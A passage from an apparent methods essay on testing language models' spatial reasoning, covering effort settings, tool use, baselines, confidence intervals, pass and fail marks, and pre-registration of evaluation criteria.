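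More reasoning effort doesn't always improve results. When mazes were given as images, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 at low effort and 29 at medium effort, perhaps because extra reasoning helps little when the model has misread the walls.

A limit on output length can also be mistaken for a limit on ability. GPT-5.5 solved only 4 of 10 harder mazes on 20×20 grids, and Rodríguez Salgado attributes this to searches that no longer fit within the limit. This explains the two failures in which the model ran out of tokens, but in the other four it finished and gave a wrong answer. Raising the limit would show how many of the failures it caused.

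### When the model writes a program

Code execution can change which claim a result supports. Suppose a model receives a maze as a text grid and writes a program that performs a breadth-first search. The program finds every square one move from the start, then every new square two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal, which guarantees a shortest path. The model had to recognise that a maze is a search problem and write correct code, but the program found the path. The same program works on any maze, so the model could have written it without considering where the walls were.

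This result supports the claim that the model can solve mazes when it can run code, but not that it can find a route unaided. The result shows somewhat more if the maze is a picture and the model first turns it into a grid without using code.

When Rodríguez Salgado disabled tools, the models still searched for a path, but in words. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote out the maze row by row, tried a path, hit a wall and tried another. He calls this brute force and concludes that high accuracy does not imply human-like spatial understanding. That seems right, although he didn't time people on the same mazes. But a model that searches in words must still track the walls and its own position. If calculating with coordinates counts as spatial reasoning, searching in words should too.

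Researchers who allow code should save it and report what it did, because programs differ in how much of the spatial work they do for the model. A model may place the door, the lamp and the sofa itself and use a program only to multiply two numbers, or it may use a program to compute the whole layout from the description, which leaves the model little spatial work to do.

Researchers should test the same model on the same questions with and without tools. *S-Agent 2.0* (2026), which uses a coding agent for spatial problems, includes such a comparison. In a separate test, it keeps the tools and swaps the software that runs the agent. Changing one thing at a time shows whether an improvement comes from the tools or from that software.

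### What effort and tools added in Humanity's Sixth Sense

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, tested whether extra effort and tools would close a large gap between models and people. Their benchmark has 522 open-ended questions about things that an image or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether two more books would fit on a shelf or who is likely to be served next at an ice-cream stand. Only 176 of the questions are in its "physical and spatial logic" category.

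*Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), from Elorian, one of the two companies behind the benchmark, warns that the published figures reflect particular model versions and effort settings. GPT-6 Astra, the best-performing model, scored 53.6% at maximum effort, compared with 93.1% for twenty people. On the physical and spatial questions, Astra again scored 53.6%, while people scored 94.9%.

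Anyone who claims that a model can't do something should test it at more than one effort setting, because the setting can change its score. Going from the lowest setting to the highest raised Astra's score on the physical and spatial questions by 12.5 points, Claude Opus 5.5's by 9.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 5.7. Astra's improvement was uneven. It scored 22% at both the lowest and highest settings on questions about what somebody or something could reach, and it lost 14 points between two of the higher settings on questions about what had happened before the scene. Some of that drop may be chance, since there were only 50 of those questions and Astra tried each one once.

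Guo and colleagues also ran four models in Claude Code or Codex on 388 of the questions. These programs let a model work in many steps and use tools, for example to crop and enlarge images.

| Model | Software | One call, no tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 30.8 | 51.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 41.2 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 28.4 | 35.8 |
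| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 54.4 | 59.3 |

Claude Fable 5.1 with tools beat Astra without them, so even the ranking of the models depends on the test conditions. The tools may not account for all of the improvement, because the models also used 12 to 14 times as many thinking tokens in Claude Code as in a single call.

The gain was only 4.8 points on questions about reach, the smallest for any type of question. The number of times a model mistook overlap in the flat picture for alignment in depth barely changed, from 102 to 101. In one question, a light bulb hangs above a man, and the model has to work out where the bulb would land if it fell. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered "behind him" on all three attempts. With tools, it measured the bulb's position precisely in pixels, drew a vertical line down the picture and concluded that the bulb would hit his head, although the measurement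 contained no information about depth.

### Number of attempts

As a control, Guo and colleagues removed the images and videos and gave Astra three attempts at each question. Its average score was 6.6%. It got 67 questions (12.8%) right at least once, but only 4 (0.8%) right all three times. A report could give any of these three percentages as the model's score.

If attempts are independent, a model that answers correctly with probability p succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and every time with probability p^k. Random guessing among four options, repeated three times, has about a 58% chance of at least one success and under a 2% chance of three. The chance level therefore has to be calculated using the same rule as the score.

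The number of moves or turns allowed also affects scores in interactive tests. *SpaceAct* allows up to 100 turns, and Astra solved 84.1% of the tasks within that limit. Within 30 turns, Astra had solved 59.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 had solved 86.4%, so a 30-turn limit would have made the difference between them look much larger.

### Wording a limited claim

A claim that respects these limits can take the following form:

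*In [month and year], [model version], given [input and prompt], with [effort] and [tools], scored [result] on [test] in [number of attempts], where [stated group of people] scored [result] and guessing would give [result].*

If nobody has measured a human or chance score, the claim should leave it out and make no comparison. Two examples from the maze results are:

- **Positive:** In April 2026, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, given pictures of mazes, the standard prompt and no tools, solved 96 of 100 in one attempt each.
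- **Negative:** In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 at low effort, given the same pictures and prompt and no tools, solved only 31 of 100 in one attempt each.

The negative example says what the model did, not what it "cannot" do. Its 90 correct answers from text grids show why this matters.

A claim about a model's ability can go beyond its test scores and still have limits. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro completely solved several kinds of problem, and credited it with understanding directions relative to a moving agent and how blocks combine into larger structures. The model made mistakes when a task combined navigation with block structures, so the evidence doesn't support extending the claim to such tasks.

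A claim that no current model can do something needs much wider testing. At a minimum, researchers should try the strongest available models in more than one input format and at several effort settings. If the claim doesn't exclude tools, the tests should allow them. Researchers should also choose the settings before they see any results.

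## Setting the pass mark and the fail mark

Suppose a criterion specifies the model, the questions and the test conditions, and the model gets 168 of 200 right. Whether 84% is good enough depends on what people compare it with and how much the score might change with a different 200 questions. Both are easy to argue about once the score is known, so the criterion has to address them before the test.

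### What to compare a score with

Chance level is the easiest reference point to calculate. Cohn and Blackwell (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, gave 28 models 5,760 questions generated from six templates. In one template, somebody walks south along the east shore of a lake, and the model must say which direction the lake is in (west). With eight possible answers, guessing would score 12.5%. The worst model scored 16%, which is probably too high to be luck with so many questions, but it was still wrong about five times in six. Beating chance shows little more than that a model isn't purely guessing. A score far below chance, like Astra Pro's on rotated objects in *Same Space or Not*, suggests that something is misleading the model.

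Chance level also depends on the guessing strategy. Some questions in *QSTRBench* give the relation of one region to another and ask for the relation in the opposite direction. For example, if x is inside y, then y contains x. In a system with eight possible relations, a random guess is right one time in eight. But four of the eight, including touching and overlapping, are the same in both directions, so a program that repeats the relation in the question would score 50%.

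The best score a program can get using only a shortcut is usually a more demanding reference point than chance. On the lake questions, for example, a short program could ignore which way the person is walking. It would name the direction opposite the shore for a lake or a park, and the shore's own direction for the sea around an island. This program should get at least five of the six templates right, or about 83% of the questions, which would beat a pass mark of 80%. If a model clearly outscored the program, that would show only that the model wasn't relying on this shortcut alone.

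A human baseline makes a score easier to interpret, but the baseline also depends on the test conditions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks under four viewing conditions. Online participants averaged 66.9% when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before seeing the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Thirteen of the twenty models tested beat the lower average, but only six beat the higher one. On one benchmark the gap between conditions was 24 points.

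Most benchmark reports don't include enough detail to detect such a problem. Kang and colleagues audited 101 of them and found that 52 had no human baseline and only one stated a time limit for human participants. Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) and concluded that current methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models.

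Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and giving them unlimited time, because this best matches how models take the test. Even then, the result can understate human ability. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, their participants scored at most 60.6%, although the published human score is 98.95%. The tests differed in several ways, but many details may have been too small to see on a fixed-size display. Matching the human score also means little when people fail the task, as on MentalMap's viewpoint questions, where the human score was 0%.

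A fixed level of reliability, such as 80%, avoids these problems and suits practical decisions, but someone has to justify the number. One mistake in five may be acceptable in a program that suggests furniture layouts but is too many in one that steers a forklift. Reaching a fixed level also doesn't show how the model compares with people or whether it used a shortcut.

Whether a model meets the pass mark can also depend on how repeated attempts are counted. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort took *QSTRBench* three times. On the hardest system, which has 22 relations between regions, it averaged 78% but answered only 67% of the questions correctly in all three runs. If each answer had independently had a 78% chance of being correct, it would have got about 47% of the questions right all three times (0.78³). So most of its successes were stable, although a substantial minority were not.

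The last reference point is how fast accuracy falls as problems get harder. If a model gets each step right with probability q, and one mistake makes the answer wrong, its accuracy after k steps will be roughly qᵏ. With q = 98%, it should score about 82% on ten-step problems and 36% on fifty-step problems. A model that scores 98% on one-step problems but 40% on ten-step problems declines much faster, which could mean that its method works only on short problems. An average over all lengths would hide this decline.

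A decline doesn't show that the spatial reasoning failed, though. *QSTRBench* cites research in which accuracy fell with the number of steps even when a separate program did all the reasoning and the model only translated the sentences into logic. Longer problems gave the model more chances to mistranslate. Step labels and relation counts can also be misleading measures of difficulty. Many "ten-step" questions in StepGame need fewer steps, and models did better on a system with 25 relations than on one with 22.

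### Why one mark is not enough

If the pass mark is 80%, a model that scores 79% on one set of questions could easily score 81% on the next, and even a true accuracy of 79% would hardly show that the model lacks spatial reasoning. Sceptics may still treat 79% as a refutation if the criterion has no separate fail mark.

Psychologists make a similar mistake when they conclude that an effect doesn't exist because their experiment failed to detect it. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) recommends deciding in advance how small an effect must be to count as negligible, then checking whether the data rule out anything larger. *Null regions* reduces this kind of test to checking whether the whole confidence interval lies outside a range chosen beforehand. A confidence interval is a range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with the observed score.

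For a spatial criterion, this gives three verdicts:

- **Pass:** the whole interval is above the pass mark.
- **Fail:** the whole interval is below the fail mark.
- **Undecided:** anything else.

Medical researchers use similar thresholds to decide whether a small pilot study justifies a full trial. *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design* describes a traffic-light system with a red threshold, a green threshold and an amber zone between them. It also advises researchers to justify their thresholds and treat them as guidelines, not strict rules. That flexibility suits a pilot, which is meant to improve the trial that follows, but it works poorly for a criterion meant to settle an argument, because each side will want to interpret the thresholds in its own favour.

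The fail mark should be low enough that people who believe in the ability would accept a score below it as a failure. It should also be well above the best shortcut-only score, or a model that relied entirely on the shortcut would rarely fail. If no mark meets both requirements, the test is too easy to pass by shortcut and needs better questions. The examples below use an illustrative pass mark of 80% and fail mark of 60%.

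### Working out the interval

Many researchers calculate a confidence interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the observed score. This method relies on the central limit theorem and works well for large tests but poorly for small ones. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about its true accuracy. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests and found that with 100 questions, these "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. For a score of 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval is about 84% to 100%.

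If p is the observed score, n the number of questions and z = 1.96, the ends of the 95% Wilson interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

For 172 correct answers out of 200, p is 0.86 and the interval runs from about 80.5% to 90.1%. The lower end is above 80%, so the model passes. The model from the start of this section scored 84%, or 168 correct answers. Its interval runs from about 78.3% to 88.4%, so its result is undecided.

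The formula looks arbitrary, but the idea behind it is simple:

1. Suppose that the model's true accuracy is exactly 80%. The standard error of its score on 200 questions is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), or about 2.8 points.
2. About 95% of the time, its score will be within 1.96 standard errors of 80%, which is 5.5 points either way.
3. The Wilson interval includes 80% if the observed score is within that range, and excludes it otherwise.
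4. To pass, the model therefore has to score above 85.5%, which means at least 172 correct answers.

The same reasoning works for the fail mark. The table shows how the verdict depends on the length of the test.

| Questions | Correct answers needed to pass | Correct answers at or below which the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 (92%) | 23 (46%) |
| 100 | 88 (88%) | 50 (50%) |
| 200 | 172 (86%) | 106 (53%) |
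| 400 | 336 (84%) | 220 (55%) |
| 1,000 | 825 (82.5%) | 569 (56.9%) |

Longer tests narrow the undecided zone, but never to less than the gap between the two marks. A model with a true accuracy of 70% will normally get an undecided result even on a long test, which seems right because the model is neither reliable nor incapable.

Under this rule, a model with a true accuracy of exactly 80% passes a 200-question test only about 2% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 86% passes about half the time. Anyone who expects a model's true accuracy to be only slightly above the pass mark should therefore plan a much longer test.

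The calculation also requires the questions to be independent. If 200 questions include five about each of 40 rooms, a model that misreads one room may get all five wrong. Bowyer and colleagues found that ignoring such clusters makes the intervals too narrow. A standard correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of questions per room and r is the correlation between answers about the same room. If r is 0.3, the 200 questions provide as much information as about 91 independent ones, and 172 correct answers are no longer enough to pass.

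### Requiring several passes

A criterion may require a model to pass several tests, for example one for each of An and colleagues' three primitives. *Three-outcome designs for external pilot trials with progression criteria* describes the same option in medicine, where a trial goes ahead only if every measure exceeds its threshold. Requiring a model to pass every test reduces the chance that it passes by luck, but also makes it harder for able models to pass.

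Suppose an able model passes each of three tests 90% of the time, which on 200 questions corresponds to a true accuracy of a little under 89%. If the tests are independent, it will pass all three only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). So more than a quarter of the time, a model that deserves to pass will not. The 73% would be somewhat higher if the model's results on the three tests tended to rise and fall together.

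Longer tests largely solve this problem. With 400 questions in each test, the same model would pass all three more than 99% of the time. Lowering the pass mark would also help, but it would let weaker models pass.

The opposite rule, which requires only one pass out of three, makes passing too easy. A model with a true accuracy of 80% on all three tests would have about a 6% chance of passing at least one, compared with 2% for a single test. Running several benchmarks and publicising the best result has the same effect. The criterion also has to state what a single failure means. If the claim covers all three primitives, failing one should refute the claim, but the model may still have the other two.

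### Running the same test again

Many models choose their words partly at random, so their scores can change when the same test is repeated. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, measured this variation by giving six models two tests of compass directions up to 30 times. One test had 100 simple questions, such as which way you face when you watch the sun set. The other was the set of 5,760 questions about lakes, islands, parks and roads.

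No combination of settings made every model give the same answers each time. Turning the randomness down to zero and fixing the random seed helped, and three runs were then usually enough to predict a future average to within about half a point. The settings also changed the average, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the large test from 55% to 59%. On the small test, the same model averaged 83.3% through Microsoft's service and 84.0% through OpenAI's. With 90 runs each, that difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is too small to matter for most purposes.

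Blackwell and colleagues report this variation as a prediction interval, a range that should contain the average of a future set of runs. For n runs whose scores have standard deviation s, it extends t × s × √(2/n) on either side of the average, where t is 4.3 for three runs. GPT-5.2's three scores on the whole of *QSTRBench* were 1,659, 1,666 and 1,663 out of 1,806, which gives 92.1% plus or minus 0.7 points. The Wilson interval for a single run is wider, at about 1.2 points either way, because it allows for other questions having been harder or easier.

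Repeating a test therefore can't replace adding questions. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimated that between 59% and 95% of the variance in coding answers came from differences between questions, depending on the model. With those figures, even infinitely many runs would narrow the confidence interval by only about 3% to 23%. The figures may differ for spatial tests, but repeated answers still shouldn't be counted as answers to new questions. If a model gets the same 168 of 200 questions right in three runs, its score is still 168 out of 200. Counting it as 504 out of 600 would raise the lower end of the interval from 78.3% to 80.9%, changing the model's result from undecided to a pass without any new questions.

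Changing details of a question that should be irrelevant can affect a model's score much more than repeating the same question. Cohn and Blackwell varied whether the person in the question was walking, cycling or unicycling, and whether the question was about "he", "she" or "I". None of this changes the correct answer, but it considerably affected the accuracy of several models. The choice of template made the largest difference. The best model, o1, scored 92% overall but only 55% on the template about roads, so it must have averaged about 99% on the other five. Cohn and Blackwell admit that the wording of the road template could be clearer, but doubt that this explains the whole gap.

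### What an average takes for granted

On the same test, GPT-4.5 got every question from five templates right and every question about roads wrong, usually by giving a direction in which the road ran. It therefore scored 83.3% overall. With 5,760 questions, the lower end of the Wilson interval is about 82%, so GPT-4.5 would pass an 80% mark despite failing one kind of question completely. Cohn and Blackwell found the pattern suspicious and wondered whether the model had been trained on their benchmark.

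Whether this should count as a pass depends on what the score is supposed to mean. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that a score never directly measures ability. Treating it as evidence of ability requires a theory, usually unstated, of how ability produces right and wrong answers. They describe several such theories, three of which are especially relevant to a pass mark.

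Classical test theory treats a score as the true score plus random error. All questions count equally, so the result depends on the average, and GPT-4.5 passes. Under item response theory, the chance of a right answer depends on the model's ability, the difficulty of the question, and how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Two models with the same average can then differ in ability if they failed different questions.

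Cognitive diagnostic models divide ability into separate skills. A language model that has all the skills a question needs still slips occasionally, and one that lacks them sometimes guesses correctly. If the slip rate is 10% and the guess rate is 25%, a language model scores about 90% on questions it has the skills for and about 25% on the rest. A score of 60% on a mixed test would suggest that it has the skills for roughly half the questions, not that it is moderately good at all of them. On this theory, GPT-4.5 could solve problems about shores and parks but lacked some skill that the road questions required.

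Jo and Wilson applied four theories to seven small open models on non-spatial tasks, including spotting sarcasm and finding rhymes. Averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, so the choice of theory may not matter much to someone who only wants to know which model is best. The choice mattered more for interpreting the results. One model was equally accurate on two tasks but had a lower estimated ability on the one with easier questions. Rewording the questions also shifted average accuracy by as much as 15 points on some tasks, and the direction varied with the model and the task. Random error should average out, but this kind of shift doesn't, and a confidence interval calculated from one wording won't reveal it.

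They accept that simple averages are useful to engineers who need quick feedback, but argue that people who use them to make scientific claims should state their assumptions. They propose an "evaluation card" that records what a higher score means, how the tasks divide into skills, which sources of variation the researchers averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusion still holds under another plausible theory.

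One overall pass mark is enough for a claim about average performance. For a claim about a general method, the criterion should also set a minimum for each kind of question and include several wordings. These minimums need to be lower than the overall mark, or the tests need to be much longer. Otherwise, an able model that passes each of six templates 90% of the time would pass all six only about half the time.

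### Blueprint-Bench 2

Andon Labs released Blueprint-Bench 2 in May 2026. An AI agent looks at about 20 photographs of each of 50 apartments and draws each apartment's floor plan, keeping notes as it goes. The human score of 0.586, which Gemini 4 Carbon has tied, seems like a natural pass mark.

A perfect plan scores 1 and the "random baseline" scores 0, which is a sensible lower reference point. In the original version of the benchmark, *Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025), models produced this baseline by drawing typical apartments without seeing any photographs. The baseline is therefore not really random, and is close to a shortcut-only score. Most of the systems tested in 2025 did no better.

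The human score is a weaker reference point, because people did only 12 of the 50 apartments. Those 12 may have been easier or harder than the rest, and the people had fewer apartments to learn from. The small sample also makes the score imprecise. If the scores for individual plans had a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval for the difference between Carbon and people would run from about −0.13 to +0.13. Under the two-mark rule, we could not tell from the tie whether Carbon is as good as people.

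It also matters what the score rewards. Before rescaling, it combines six measures:

| Measure | Weight (%) |
|---|---|
| Which rooms connect to which | 50 |
| How many doors each room has | 20 |
| How densely the rooms are connected overall | 10 |
| Number of rooms | 10 |
| Number of doors | 5 |
| Orientation of the doors | 5 |

The score therefore depends mostly on the connections between rooms, and room shapes don't affect it. A plan with the right doors between the right rooms can score very well even if a long, narrow kitchen has become square.

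The scoring also ignores rotations and reflections. Ignoring rotations is reasonable because photographs don't usually show which way is north, but a reflection swaps left and right. If the bedroom is on your left and the bathroom on your right as you enter the apartment, a mirror-image plan that swaps them can still get full marks. The score is therefore evidence of whether a model knows how rooms connect, but very little evidence of whether it can tell left from right.

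Petersson and colleagues' original scoring may also have lowered the human score because it identified rooms only by their rank in size. In their tests, people got every connection between rooms right but sometimes misjudged which room was larger. Suppose an apartment has, from largest to smallest, a living room (1), a bedroom (2), a kitchen (3) and a bathroom (4). The living room connects to the bedroom (1–2) and the kitchen (1–3), and the bedroom connects to the bathroom (2–4). Someone draws every door correctly but makes the kitchen slightly larger than the bedroom. The kitchen becomes room 2 and the bedroom room 3, so the connections become 1–2, 1–3 and 3–4.

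The scoring divides the number of connections the plans share (two) by the number that appear in either plan (four), so this measure, which carries half the weight, falls from 1 to 0.5. The correlation between the numbers of doors falls from 1 to 0. The plan keeps only 55% of the marks before rescaling, although every door is in the right place. If Blueprint-Bench 2 still identifies rooms this way, its human score understates how well people understood the layouts, and a model could match that score while making more serious mistakes.

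In a fairer comparison, the same group of people would draw all 50 apartments, and researchers would subtract the group's score from the model's for each apartment. The Wilson interval doesn't apply because each plan gets a score between 0 and 1 rather than a right or wrong verdict, but researchers can calculate an interval for the average difference. They could decide beforehand that the model matches people if the whole interval is above −0.05, and falls short if the whole interval is below −0.05. To include left and right in the claim, they would also have to stop accepting mirror-image plans.

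## Committing to the criterion before the results are known

A pass mark of 80% is of little use if the person who chose it can raise it to 90% after seeing the score. Researchers in medicine and psychology guard against this with pre-registration, making a time-stamped record of their predictions, tests and decision rules before they collect any data. The same procedure works for claims about spatial reasoning, and each step rules out an excuse that someone might use later.

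1. Write down the claim, the rival explanation and what each predicts. For example, a model that keeps one layout of a described room should be able to relate pairs of objects that no sentence connects, and a model that only repeats the description should not. Neither side can then say that it meant something else by spatial reasoning.
2. Fix the questions, or the program that generates them. Nobody can then discard the questions a model failed as unfair, or add harder ones because it passed.
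3. Fix the scoring and exclusions. Suppose a model gets 168 of 200 questions right and refuses to answer 6. With the illustrative marks of 80% and 60%, the result is undecided if refusals count as wrong, but a pass if they don't count at all (168 of 194). A rule made in advance stops people from choosing the version they prefer.
4. State both the pass mark and the fail mark. Nobody can then describe a near miss as a pass or as a refutation.
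5. Deposit the record with a service that neither side controls and that stamps the date, such as the Open Science Framework (OSF). This removes the excuse that a rule invented afterwards was the plan all along.
6. Run the test with the model and settings in the record, and count every run. A bad result can't then become a practice run, and a good one can't be the best of several that nobody mentions.
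7. Report every departure from the record and, where possible, the result under the original rule. Nobody can then leave out a change because it seemed too small to matter.

Departures from a registered plan are common, and they do little harm if readers can see them. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, registered an evaluation on OSF and filed an amendment about 15 hours later to cover another version of the model. That version had not yet made any test predictions, but Li disclosed that three of its design choices drew on the earlier version's test results, so readers can tell that the later test wasn't completely blind.

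*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a paper on how language models learn rules, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. This practice is worth copying because researchers are often tempted to call a test broken only when they dislike the result.

### When the model is already available

Pre-registration works best when the data don't exist yet. A released language model will answer questions at any time, so a researcher could privately adjust the prompt until the model passes or fails, and only then register the test. The time stamp would be genuine, but it would be little evidence that the researcher set the criterion before seeing the results.

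Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest registering the whole procedure and running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. The registration has to define "eligible" precisely enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies. With the four developers they considered, the wait would have averaged 14.5 days.

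They tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models had to classify 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by people or by AI. In the other, models had to pick which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the later day was lower about half the time. Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings, 17 of 23 false results on the reviews and 32 of 44 on the diaries did not reproduce with the next model.

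The diary figure is less impressive than it looks, because a false result there meant choosing the later day at least 53% of the time, and a model guessing at random on 100 diaries would do that about 31% of the time. So some of the false results were probably luck and would usually disappear on a rerun anyway. The protocol is still useful, because a criterion should be protected from lucky results as well as from tailored prompts.

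Waiting for the next model works for claims about what current models in general can do. It doesn't work for a claim about GPT-6 Astra, which anyone can already test. For that claim, the questions have to be new, and researchers should generate them after depositing the record.

### Physics in invented worlds

Zhang's *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) is a detailed example of committing to a criterion in advance. The study is about physics, but most of the procedure would carry over to spatial reasoning. Zhang wanted to know whether models could work out unfamiliar laws of nature or only recite familiar ones, so he described three worlds in which ordinary physics doesn't hold.

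In one world, force determines an object's speed rather than its acceleration, so a block stops as soon as nobody pulls it. Another follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster. In the third, called Decay World, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second, including the swing of a pendulum and the temperature of a sealed cup of tea.

A model read 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and had to state the rules behind them without using words such as "gravity" or "energy". It then rewrote the rules in a form someone else could apply, and used them to predict what would happen in new situations. Each stage ran in a fresh session. A run passed only if all three stages did, and in two of the worlds the rules also had to be well organised. The table shows how many of five runs each model passed.

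| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push determines speed | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's physics | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 15 |

Before collecting the data, Zhang put the predictions, the pass and fail rules, the exact prompts and the judging scripts for each world into one file. He then computed the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and tagged that version in version control. Whenever someone tried to save a change to the project, software recomputed the hash and rejected the change if the hash no longer matched.

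Zhang's rule for handling flaws was to leave the original file unchanged, create a new version with its own hash, and flag the difference in the results. In practice, he used separate versions to change a prompt so that it asked for the smallest possible set of rules, with links between them. In the world where a push determines speed, GPT-5.5 failed the organisation requirement in all five runs with the old prompt and in three with the new one. The totals for that world and for Aristotle's world come from the new prompt, but both versions remain on record.

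The results show why it matters to fix the rules first. Without the organisation requirement, the total for the world where a push determines speed would have been 9 of 15, and GPT-5.5 would have passed every run. In Decay World, all 60 numerical predictions had the right direction and 37 also had the right size. An enthusiast would prefer to report the 60 correct directions and a sceptic would prefer to report the 0 of 15, but the rule in the file had already determined which result counted.

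The wrong sizes mostly came from reverting to ordinary physics. A pendulum released at 10 degrees should swing to about 7.4 degrees after 30 seconds in Decay World. A model that applies the 1% loss per second to the pendulum's energy would get about 8.6 degrees, because the size of the swing depends on the square root of the energy.

One of Zhang's own predictions failed too. He had expected the most common mistake in stating the rules of Decay World to be attributing the decay to a hidden quantity such as energy. That mistake accounted for only one of the eight failures at that stage, while four came from not recognising that everything decays at the same rate. If the prediction had not been in the file, it would have been easy to leave out of the paper.

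Fixing the rules didn't ensure that the judges applied them consistently. Two language models judged every answer, and in all three worlds they disagreed more than 25% of the time, the threshold Zhang had set for a human audit. In the first audited rounds, the audit supported the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disputes about Aristotle's world, but the Claude judge in 10 of 12 disputes about the world where a push determines speed. Either judge alone would have been unreliable in at least one world. Anyone whose criterion relies on judgement should therefore also decide in advance who settles disagreements.

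Zhang's description of his pre-registration as irreversible seems a little strong. Whoever controls a project's files can usually rewrite the files' history and switch off the checks, so the record would be more convincing if someone independent held a dated copy. The study also has only five runs per model in each world and no human scores, so the result of 0 of 15 doesn't show that models do worse than people.

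### What a report should disclose

Readers of an AI company's report often can't tell whether any result would have led the company to a different conclusion. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard to address this. They wrote it for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, though they think it could easily be extended to other areas.

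To meet the minimum for one reporting criterion, a report has to state what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, it also has to state whether the developer had registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. In a fictional example, a company tells the British and American government AI institutes beforehand that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold, one of which is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.

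The standard covers how well a company reports its tests, not how good the tests are. Read literally, it would give full credit to a company that plainly reported that nobody had registered anything in advance. Such a disclosure is still better than silence, because readers would know how much flexibility the company had.

A company can say in advance which result would change its conclusion, whether it hopes for a high score, as when it advertises spatial reasoning, or a low one, as it usually does when testing for dangerous abilities.

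*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists what should accompany published results of AI tests in general, based on 52 papers and interviews with 12 people. The list includes pre-registration of the test's design, a protocol fixed before the run, questions held back from publication, and checks for contamination (test questions in a model's training data).

Their online tool automatically fills in cards for existing results, but it leaves commitments made before a run to separate pre-registration systems, because published results seldom contain them. A card can help readers compare scores, but they still need the dated record to find out whether the criterion was set before the results were known. Outside checks are also rare. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model and benchmark combinations in the tool.

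### Secret questions that others can check

Publishing the questions in advance lets critics look for mistakes and shortcuts, but the questions may then end up in the next model's training data. If the researchers keep them secret, a model can't memorise them, but nobody else can check that they are fair or that they stayed the same. Researchers can manage this conflict in four main ways.

| Method | What others can check | Main weakness |
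|---|---|---|
| Publish a hash and release the questions later | That the file hasn't changed | Nobody can judge the questions until their release |
| Hold back some of the questions | The published ones | The developer may see the rest during testing |
| Generate new questions for each test | The program, and the questions afterwards | Models can learn the program's templates |
| Show the questions to a trusted third party | The third party's statement | Readers have to trust the third party |

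Researchers can commit to a file without revealing it by publishing its hash, a code computed from the file's contents, before the test. They publish the file afterwards, and anyone can recompute the hash to see whether it matches. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) recorded hashes for the data files, the scoring program and the hypotheses, among other things, before producing any answers. When the researchers found a measurement flaw in other tests, they added a dated amendment to the next test before reading any of its answers.

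A hash doesn't show when somebody made it. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) and *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) both acknowledge that their hashes and times are in the researchers' own records. Posting the hash on a public registry as well would take little effort. A registry that lists everything a researcher has deposited also makes it harder to commit to ten criteria and reveal only the one that worked.

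Someone may be able to work out the contents of a short file from its hash. If the file contains only a pass mark in whole percentages, for example, they can compute the hashes of all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this.

Held-back questions can reveal memorisation, since a model that has memorised the published questions should do worse on the held-back ones. But testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer's computers, so they are no longer completely secret. Researchers should be cautious about reusing them to test that developer's later models.

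Generating fresh questions with a program seems to be the best choice for most text-based spatial tests. Researchers can publish the program and everything else in the criterion, because the questions don't exist yet. A starting number, called a seed, determines which questions the program produces. If the record says the seed will be the result of a particular lottery draw the following week, nobody can try several seeds and pick a convenient one.

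Photographs of real rooms are harder to produce on demand, so tests that use them will probably need a hash and a third party. McCaslin and colleagues similarly recommend that developers leave dangerous details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement.

### Getting opponents to agree on a test

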